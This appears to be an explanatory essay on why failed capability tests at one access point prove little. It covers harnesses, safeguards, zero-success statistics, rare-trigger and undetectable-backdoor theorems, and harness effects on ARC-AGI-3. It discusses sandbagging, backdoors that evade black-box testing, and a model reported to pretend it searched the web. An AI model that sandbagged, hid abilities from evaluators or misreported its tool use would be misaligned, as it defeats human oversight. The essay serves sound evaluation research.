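# Whether testing an AI model at one access point can show that it lacks a capability

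## What an access point is, and why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Capability evaluation means testing what an AI model can do. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests on large language models, which are programs that apply billions of learned numbers, called weights, to an input to produce text and, more recently, computer commands. Many tests measure usefulness, such as skill at coding or medicine. Others look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody build a biological weapon, and here the testers usually hope the model fails. A failure would be reassuring if it showed that the model lacks the ability. But every test reaches the weights through some product, interface or other software, which may have caused the failure.

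### One model, four ways in

Suppose a company has trained a model, and someone wants to know whether it can exploit a buffer overflow. (That is a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, and an attacker can use the overspill to take the program over.)

The company sells a chat product. It has trained the model to decline requests for working attacks, and it filters both what users type and what the model returns. The tester asks for an exploit and gets a refusal.

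The company also sells a programming interface that lets customers' software send input to the model. This time the tester uses it to connect the model to a debugger. The model writes an exploit, the debugger returns a crash report, and the model revises the exploit. On the thirtieth round, it works.

The company keeps a helpful-only copy, a version without the refusal training, for its own staff. This copy writes exploit code at the first request, but much of that code may not run because the copy has no debugger attached.

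Finally, the company puts the weights online. Anyone with the hardware can now train the model further on a few hundred worked examples of exploits, or inspect the numbers it computes between input and output.

Each of the four is an access point: the combination of interface, context, permissions and model configuration through which a test reaches a model. A tester who knew only the chat product might well report that the model cannot exploit buffer overflows. (The picture cheats a little. Refusal training changes the weights, so the helpful-only copy is strictly a sibling of the model in the chat product. Testers treat the two as one model because they expect refusal training to change what the model will do and to leave its skill alone, which is an assumption.)

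The refusal training and the filters are safeguards, which stop a deployed model from giving certain help. A harness is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, like the software that returns the crash report and lets the model try again. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, by anything from rewording a question to attaching the debugger. Fine-tuning is a kind of elicitation that trains an existing model further on a small set of examples or rewards, like those few hundred worked exploits. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. If they differ reliably between flawed and sound programs, the network carries some information about the flaw, even when its written answer misses the flaw.

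Researchers also sort access by how much of the model it exposes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms from software testing. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and sees outputs, as in the chat product. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester see and change everything, including the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels.

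Whether access is black-box is separate from whether the system has safeguards. Charnock and colleagues class access to a helpful-only model as black-box if the interface returns only text. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access prevents testers from studying the filters apart from the rest of the system. A tester who receives a refusal therefore cannot tell which part of the system produced it.

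### What the word "capability" attaches to

It is not obvious what "the model" refers to in a sentence like "the model can exploit buffer overflows". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which turns a list of word fragments into a score for each possible next fragment. They call everything else background conditions, including the prompt, the rule for picking a fragment from the scores, the content filters, and any instructions a company inserts before the user's first message. They regard this division as largely a convention.

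*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes two natural places to draw the boundary. One is around the bare weights, so that a tool's output is just more input. The other is around the whole deployed system, so that swapping a tool produces a different system. Either works, but it is a mistake to switch between them mid-argument and treat a test of the deployed system as a test of the weights.

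Naming the configuration avoids this. A capability is a model's ability to do a stated kind of task, in a stated configuration, at a stated success rate. An example of a capability claim is "This model, with a debugger and thirty attempts, exploits seven in ten of these overflows." "This model can hack" barely qualifies because it omits the configuration and the success rate.

The rate matters because a single success can be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. On some run it would print a working exploit, but nobody would credit it with any skill. They also describe a model that is instructed to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. It gives the right answer without doing the addition.

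*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present in a model M when E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ, where m is a score, E is its average over a range of questions q and prompts p, and τ is a baseline. The average must be significantly above the baseline and remain so under small changes of wording. But an average can miss a capability that appears only under rare prompts. If all prompts count equally, a model that exploits every overflow under one odd prompt in a thousand, and none under the others, scores close to zero, even though an attacker needs only that one prompt.

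*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance from best-case performance, which is what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to get past incidental failures. The paper favours letting humans step in when a refusal, a CAPTCHA or broken infrastructure stalls a run, since these obstacles are unrelated to the capability being tested.

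### Present somewhere, absent everywhere

Harding and Sharadin suggest that practitioners already define a model as able to do X, roughly, if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X. Under this definition, reliable success in one set of conditions is enough to show that the model has the capability. Showing that it lacks the capability requires showing that it fails in every set of conditions, and a failed test covers only one.

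The possible tests include every prompt, every combination of tools, every amount of computation and, if the rules allow it, every course of fine-tuning. No one can run them all, so a claim that a model lacks a capability makes sense only within a stated range. For example, the claim might be that no user of the chat product gets a working exploit, or that no team of five gets one with the weights and a month of work. Even then, a single failure does not establish the claim unless the range contains only one access point and one attempt.

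Passes can also mislead, as the 57 case shows. But a tester can immediately check a suspicious pass by changing 23 to 24 or by using programs that the model cannot have memorised. There is no equally simple check for a failure, because what was missing may be something the tester never thought of. Some failures, though, are recognisably not attempts at the task. Harding and Sharadin propose counting successes only over outputs that are best explained as attempts. Under that rule, the apology from the chat product would not count as evidence either way about skill.

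Two formal papers try to establish how serious the problem is. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies models whose behaviour changes in particular contexts. If the evaluator can expect to meet at most a handful of those contexts among the test inputs, black-box testing leaves an error that even adaptive questioning cannot remove. Under the paper's assumptions, white-box probing overcomes this limit.

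Mahran treats a case in which asking more questions of the same kind does not help. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator, and understands well how the evaluator sees things, can answer as though it drew fewer, and its behaviour will not reveal the difference. This is the main theoretical basis for the worry about sandbagging, or performing below one's ability in a test. The result concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but not sufficient.

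Published research often leaves the range out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about specific models. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclose whether the reasoning was switched on. They argue that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. They did not rerun any of the studies, so we don't know how many "AI fails at this" findings would be reversed at a better access point.

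### Three claims inside "the model cannot"

Even with the range stated, "the model cannot do X" may express any of three claims, and different decisions rest on them.

Saying that a model lacks capability X may mean that its weights do not hold X, perhaps because the training data never covered the subject. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it, and latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the activations while the model runs) can elicit it. Absence from the weights matters most to people who worry about what a system might do on its own, because restrictions on users don't address that risk. A developer who claims to have deleted dangerous knowledge from a model is also claiming that the weights no longer hold it.

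Alternatively, the weights may hold X, but no feasible effort can elicit it. What is feasible depends on who is trying and their budget. A company relies on this kind of claim when it decides whether to put weights online or how much to spend on guarding them against theft, since whoever obtains the weights can use any method they can afford. The distinction between latent and absent capabilities also matters somewhat less here, because someone who downloads the weights and has the right examples can teach the model what it lacked. The company would want to know how much that teaching costs.

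The claim may instead be that a given user can't do X with a given product. Launching a chat service requires no stronger claim. It can be true even if the model exploits overflows easily, as long as the safeguards hold and the weights stay with the developer. It can also be false even if the model could never do X by itself. Harding and Sharadin separate "the model is able to create malware" from "inexperienced programmers are able to create malware using the model", and they note that the second might be true even where the first is false. Presumably the programmer fills in the steps that the model gets wrong.

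The apology in the chat product is rather weak evidence about what chat users can get, since the next user may phrase the request better. It gives a regulator almost no information about the weights.

### Why developers and regulators want a negative result

If a model cannot cause a harm, nobody has to ask whether its filters would hold or whether its users are honest, so inability is unusually convenient to show. Several developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and require stronger protections for a model that reaches one. A developer who declares a threshold "not reached" does not have to add those protections. Developers often base this declaration on tests that the model failed.

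Charnock and colleagues write that companies increasingly use external test results to show governments and other interested parties that a model is safe enough to deploy. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Evaluators risk a false negative, a test result that shows a capability as absent when it is present. The risk is greater for those who can test only the commercial product, because its safeguards can obscure how capable the model is.

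According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It cites Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers who have warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

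### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that better tests of the same kind will not remove the difficulty. They dispute a premise they find in many safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe): a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not demonstrate in evaluations.

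They accept that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability, since a model that finds a certain class of software flaw can do at least that much. But they deny that evaluations establish upper bounds, because nobody has a principled method for telling whether elicitation has produced a model's best performance. More fine-tuning, a better harness or a new way of interacting with the model might turn a failure into a success. Material in the prompt might also do this, because a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task could pick up what it is missing from the text it is given.

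The main example is the buffer overflow. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the overflows. A Google security team then built a new harness, Project Naptime, and with it the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

The jump is enormous, but it is one case, and it shows that one early test was weak. How weak early tests usually are is a separate question. The example also flatters the testers in a way, since at 100% there was nothing left to elicit on that benchmark. Had the new harness stopped at 20%, nobody could have said whether 20% was the ceiling of the model or of the harness. (When *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* calls an agent's best case an "upper bound", the term means something else. In Barnett and Thiergart's sense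 the best run on record is still a lower bound.)

Barnett and Thiergart think a failed test can be informative about human misuse, because evaluators only have to find what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. If the evaluators have a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune it, and the attackers have neither, then the evaluators' failure begins to count as evidence that attackers would fail too. But the evaluators must also be better at drawing out capabilities than the attackers, who may include states, and the weights must not leak. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short.

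They see no such possibility when a misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, acts by itself. It might use abilities that no tester had found, and fine-tuning cannot draw out skills for which humans have no training examples. For misuse, evaluators could at least try to show that nobody with certain stated means can get the model to do something, which is a narrower claim than that the model cannot do it. To test that claim, they would need those means themselves, and preferably rather more.

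## What many failed attempts show about one access point

Suppose the tester from the buffer-overflow example makes 300 attempts instead of one at a single access point, the programming interface with the debugger attached, and they all fail. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would usually fail all 300 too, so this result doesn't show that the success rate is 0%.

### Zero out of 300

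Call the true success rate p and the number of attempts n. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 300, the limit is 0.99%.

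This is an upper limit at 95% confidence, which means that a model with a success rate of 1% or more would fail 300 times in a row less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, since that would depend on how likely the various rates were before the test.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 0.1% |
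|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a three in four chance of failing every one of 300 attempts. In 10,000 attempts, it would succeed about ten times on average and would be very unlikely to fail every time.

Better statistics won't reveal much more from a record with no passes. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, arrives at the same expression, with the tolerated error in place of 0.05, as a limit on what can be certified from n identical clean results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) sets the exact lower limit for a pass/fail test with no passes at 0. The 300 failures are consistent with both a model that cannot do the task at all and one that succeeds in one attempt out of 150.

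Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare secret tokens in a way that does not leak information through timing. Two thousand runs of either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contain no insecure comparison, so nobody could tell from those runs whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had. They also point to published safety tests that found zero failures, including one in which a model did no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, that result is consistent with a misgrading rate as high as about 0.11%.

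(Those tests look for bad behaviour, whereas a capability test looks for successes. The arithmetic is the same, though a model that behaves well may still have the ability to behave badly.)

### The attacker's attempts

An attacker cares less about the success rate per attempt than about succeeding once before giving up. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. For a single task with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

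If we put the upper limit from a failed test into this formula, with k equal to n, the answer is always 95%. So after 300 failures, a tester still can't rule out that the model would give the next person who makes 300 attempts a 95% chance of getting a working exploit. Ruling out a chance of 1% or more would take roughly 90,000 failures in a row. This matters more when attempts are easy to check. An attacker can run 300 candidate exploits overnight and keep any that work, but someone who has to try each recipe in a laboratory can't test that many so quickly.

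The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but this gives answers that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's coding model Codex, counts combinations instead. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in 300 samples, pass@100 comes out at 33%, while the obvious method gives 28%. With no successes, the estimate is 0 for every k up to n, so it does not help with a clean record.

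The estimate also assumes that each sample is an independent draw from the model and that n is reasonably large relative to k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states. Independence can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a model that always picks the most probable next word will give the same answer 300 times, which amounts to one attempt.

Averages over several tasks can also mislead. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a made-up example with three tasks. One system solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single attempt, the first system's average success rate is 53% and the second's is 13%. With 20 attempts per task, the second leads by 84% to 67%, because the first still almost never solves the first task. If that task is the dangerous one, the single-attempt average ranks the two systems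 in the wrong order.

Real models show something similar. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with safety training on 313 harmful requests, using no tricks to get round the training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most probable answer. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

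Some of that rise may come from errors by the judge, which was itself a trained model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. The Olmo figure suggests that the judge made fewer errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers. It would still be worth having people read the rare hits.

### Which attempts the limit covers

The derivation assumed that every attempt had the same chance p, or at least that the tester drew each attempt independently from one fixed mixture of prompts and settings. The limit therefore applies only to that mixture, which may be a single prompt if all 300 attempts used the same one. If the tester drew prompts at random from a large collection, the limit applies to the average over the collection, which could still contain a few prompts that work every time.

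Angell's team found that ordinary rewrites of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Sampling a model 1,000 times can also fail to produce a correct answer that its internal signals favour, and trying more wordings may not fix this.

The model has a separate success rate at each interface, and the 300 attempts give no information about its rate at a different one. No number of failures in the old harness would have shown what GPT-4 Turbo could do in Project Naptime. Combining failures from several access points might show more, but that requires an argument about how the access points are related, which the formula does not provide.

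### A trigger that tests rarely meet

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, by Vishal Srivastava of Johns Hopkins University, analyzes how badly a test can mislead when its inputs differ from those in actual use. It considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow but which is used where it snows on nearly every trip.

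The tester makes m queries to estimate the average harm score of the model's outputs in use. Each output has a harm score between 0 and 1. A trigger appears with probability ε among the test inputs and with a larger probability δ among the inputs in use. L is the gap between the average score on triggers and the average score on other inputs.

Take a passive tester, who draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. With probability (1 − ε)^m none of them is a trigger, and then the safe and the unsafe model look the same. But their average harm in use differs by at least δL, and no single estimate can be close to both values. Srivastava proves that for one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate is at least

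(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Let ε be 0.001, δ be 0.5 and L be 1. After 300 queries the second factor is 0.74, which is the same 74% as before, and the error is at least 0.093. After 10,000 queries the bound has dropped below 0.00001. (The constant is on the cautious side. When two models look identical, an estimate misses by at least half the gap on average, so the bound could be twice as high.)

An adaptive tester chooses each query in the light of the earlier answers. To defeat this, the proof scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so that every new query hits one with probability ε however cleverly the tester picks it. The bound becomes

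(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε and L and 300 queries, this is only 0.000175, because triggers scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. A tester who always answered "safe", whatever the evidence, would be off by only about 0.001. So although the theorem shows that clever testing does not help find such a trigger, missing it causes very little error here.

The danger can be rare in testing and common in use, even with an adaptive tester, only if somebody knows where the triggers are. Srivastava builds this case from a trapdoor one-way function, which anyone with its description can compute but only the holder of a secret, the trapdoor, can feasibly run backwards. Every input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when the function turns the second part into the first. If each part is 128 bits long, a random input has a one in 2^128 chance of being a trigger. The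 party that deploys the model has the trapdoor and can make every input a trigger, so δ is 1. A tester who lacks the trapdoor and has a realistic amount of computing power can do no better than guess whether the model is safe.

This holds only if the tester cannot compute the function even forwards. A tester who can compute it could pick a second part, compute the matching first part and set off the trigger. Someone with the weights might be able to do this if they could locate the function in the network.

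The simplest theorem is probably the most useful. If a fraction ε of queries are triggers, a passive tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to meet at least one with probability 1 − η. For ε = 0.001, that is 2,996 queries for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. At 95%, the formula is approximately the 3/n rule solved for n.

The last theorem gives the tester white-box access and a probe, a small classifier that reads from the activations whether an input is a trigger. The quality of the probe is γ, the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it leaves alone, minus 1. To estimate the harm in use to within ε_R, with failure probability η, the theorem asks for

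m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

samples, both from the test distribution and from actual use. The rarity of the triggers in testing has dropped out of the formula. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.1 and η = 0.05, the theorem asks for about 15,400 of each.

This result is weaker than it looks because the white-box tester receives samples of the inputs in actual use, which the black-box testers never get. Anyone who has such samples and can score the outputs could get the same accuracy without a probe by running the model on 185 of them and averaging the scores. The samples seem to remove the barrier more than the access to the weights does.

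The proof also contains a mistake. Suppose the probe is again right 90% of the time, triggers make up 10% of the inputs, and harm is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The true average harm is 0.1, but the proposed estimate settles near 0.012, and more samples don't correct it. The formula seems fixable if the tester knows the probe's accuracy. But the theorem takes that accuracy as given, and measuring it would require known triggers.

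As the preprint acknowledges, it constructs worst-case models, and its bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. It also concerns average harm, whereas a capability test checks whether the model can succeed at all. The counting argument still applies if "trigger" is taken to mean "an input on which the model shows the ability". If the share of such inputs, ε, in what the tester draws from is less than about 3/m, then m failures in a row would happen more than 5% of the time even though the model has the ability. If the ability only appears with a debugger, and the access point has no debugger, then ε is zero and no number of attempts will reveal the ability.

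### Behaviour planted so that no feasible test finds it

Srivastava's cryptographic case has a better-known predecessor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it, without the bank ever noticing.

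They prove that this is possible for any classifier if the bank can only submit inputs and see decisions. The construction uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. Roughly, the altered classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Without the key, nobody with feasible computing power can find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. They also show that the backdoor can survive further training, so a few rounds of fine-tuning by the bank may not remove it.

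"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves a stronger result for certain simple types of model, including networks with one hidden layer and random features. Even someone who can inspect all the weights and the training data cannot tell a clean model of these types from a backdoored one. There is no such proof for large language models. Both results rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and both require a trainer who intends to deceive. A developer testing its own model in good faith has other reasons to worry about a false negative. But an outside evaluator who does not trust the developer cannot exclude a hidden ability by black-box testing alone, whatever the budget.

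### From a small test to large-scale use

Most rare behaviour is presumably rare by accident, and in those cases there are better methods than plain counting. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, yet events this rare can become certain to happen eventually when a model is heavily used.

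One alternative to brute-force sampling is importance sampling. Angell's team altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this altered copy, and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. An answer that the copy was 100 times as likely to write as the original therefore counted for one hundredth. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

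Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety fine-tuning. They take the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each next word and apply it in reverse, going past the original model until failures are common. Then they measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back down. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method works only for failures that fine-tuning suppressed. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and use its internal signals to decide which half-written answers to sample from more. All three methods need some information from inside the model, so a tester who has access only to the chat product has to estimate the rate by counting.

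*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses a slightly different problem. A developer has tested a few hundred prompts without seeing the behaviour and wants to know what will happen with a hundred times as many. The paper assigns each prompt an elicitation probability instead of a pass or a fail. This is the chance that one sampled answer to the prompt shows the behaviour, and it can be small without being zero. The danger at scale comes mostly from the few prompts where it is largest.

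The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, suggests that the score exceeded by only one prompt in n should rise in a straight line with log n. The method therefore fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. A test of 1,000 prompts shows how the score rises from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the extended line gives a forecast for the top 0.001%, which matters when users send 100,000 prompts.

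They tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the misses can be large. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's word probabilities. The method also forecast well in a smaller experiment that sampled answers repeatedly.

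The experiments only cover deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues hope that the line continues to millions or billions of prompts, but checking that would have been too expensive. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. In a real deployment, the prompts would differ from the test prompts if attackers adapted to the model's answers or users put it to new purposes. The line also describes the model only in the configuration they measured, so it may not hold if the model is given a new tool.

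OpenAI has since compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with its behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts were off by no more than a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also note that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million.

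To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment, keeping the model and the users' messages the same. The largest errors mostly remained. The researchers attribute these errors to differences between the test environment and the product, and their main suspicion is that the test used different software to generate the replies. If the two environments had matched, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

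## How safeguards, tools and compute budgets change a score

OpenAI's researchers suspected that differences in the software used to generate replies had made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 less accurate. Such a difference can turn a pass into a failure in a capability test. A filter may stop a request before the model answers it, or refusal training may lead the model to decline it. The harness determines which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can still see, and the tester's budget determines when it has to stop.

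### One set of weights under two names

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos, which relaxes some of these safeguards, is for vetted people and organisations.

The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had the same design, which Anthropic explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

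For its hacking tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests outright, and did not try to evade the classifiers. Fable made no progress on the tasks. Yet Anthropic described Mythos 5, which has the same weights, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, so Fable's failure reflected the classifiers rather than a lack of capability in the underlying model.

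A refusal from Fable does not show that Mythos would fail. If anything, it is weak evidence that Mythos would succeed, because Anthropic put the classifiers where it believed the model was strong. The evidence is weak because the classifiers also catch many easy and harmless questions.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 could mislead a tester more than a refusal would. Fable 5 hands most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so someone who gave it a biology exam and ignored the fallback notices would mostly be grading Opus 4.8. Outside the filtered areas, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are nearly interchangeable. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. If Fable 5 fails at a tax problem with no fallback, Mythos 5 would probably fail too.

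Mythos can also refuse requests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one part of the system card and "more permissive safeguards" in another. The second description fits Anthropic's test results better, since Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Those refusals presumably come from training, in which case switching off every filter would not remove them.

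Evaluators ask for a helpful-only model with the filters off because either measure alone leaves a source of refusals in place. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused, which left its skill untested. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short, which is evidence that it lacked the skill.

The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did better on Anthropic's influence-campaign test. Its score fell in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the people being influenced were simulated. Still, Anthropic would have seen no sign of this possible capability if it had tested only versions that refuse.

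Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a gap in scores between a helpful-only model and the released one could partly reflect a difference in skill. Comparing Fable with Mythos is cleaner in this respect, but it isolates only the effect of the filters.

### Two harnesses and one set of games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with a human.

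ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day the model launched. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and a cost for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
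|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two figures that people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in each harness and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the comparison is 62.7% to 98.6%. The harness mattered more than the effort: with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it ever did in the Standard harness. (It is odd that "none" beats "low" in the Standard harness. ARC Prize reports single runs and does not average, so this may be noise.)

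The harnesses differ in what Astra retains between requests. In the Standard harness, it retains only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and, when the conversation gets long, replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI had examined the effect of memory two months earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness as it worked in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game again before each move. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

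When OpenAI kept Sol's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness was unlike Sol's training.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it makes scores comparable, since every company's model gets the same minimal interface, and that it supplies all the information needed to solve each game. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions.

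There is reason to distrust scores obtained with elaborate harnesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had evidently built their own solution to the familiar game into the harness.

But the Provider Adapter is a different kind of harness. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that companies with different settings may not be competing on equal terms.

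TNW's article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the private games, as many reports did, because Sol was tested with the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

If a capability is defined for a stated configuration, both of Astra's scores are correct. But the higher score should be the basis for judging whether Astra lacks the ability to solve these games, because retained reasoning contains no hints about the games beyond what the model has worked out for itself. The lower score measures a different skill, which is how well Astra does when it has to write down everything it will need later.

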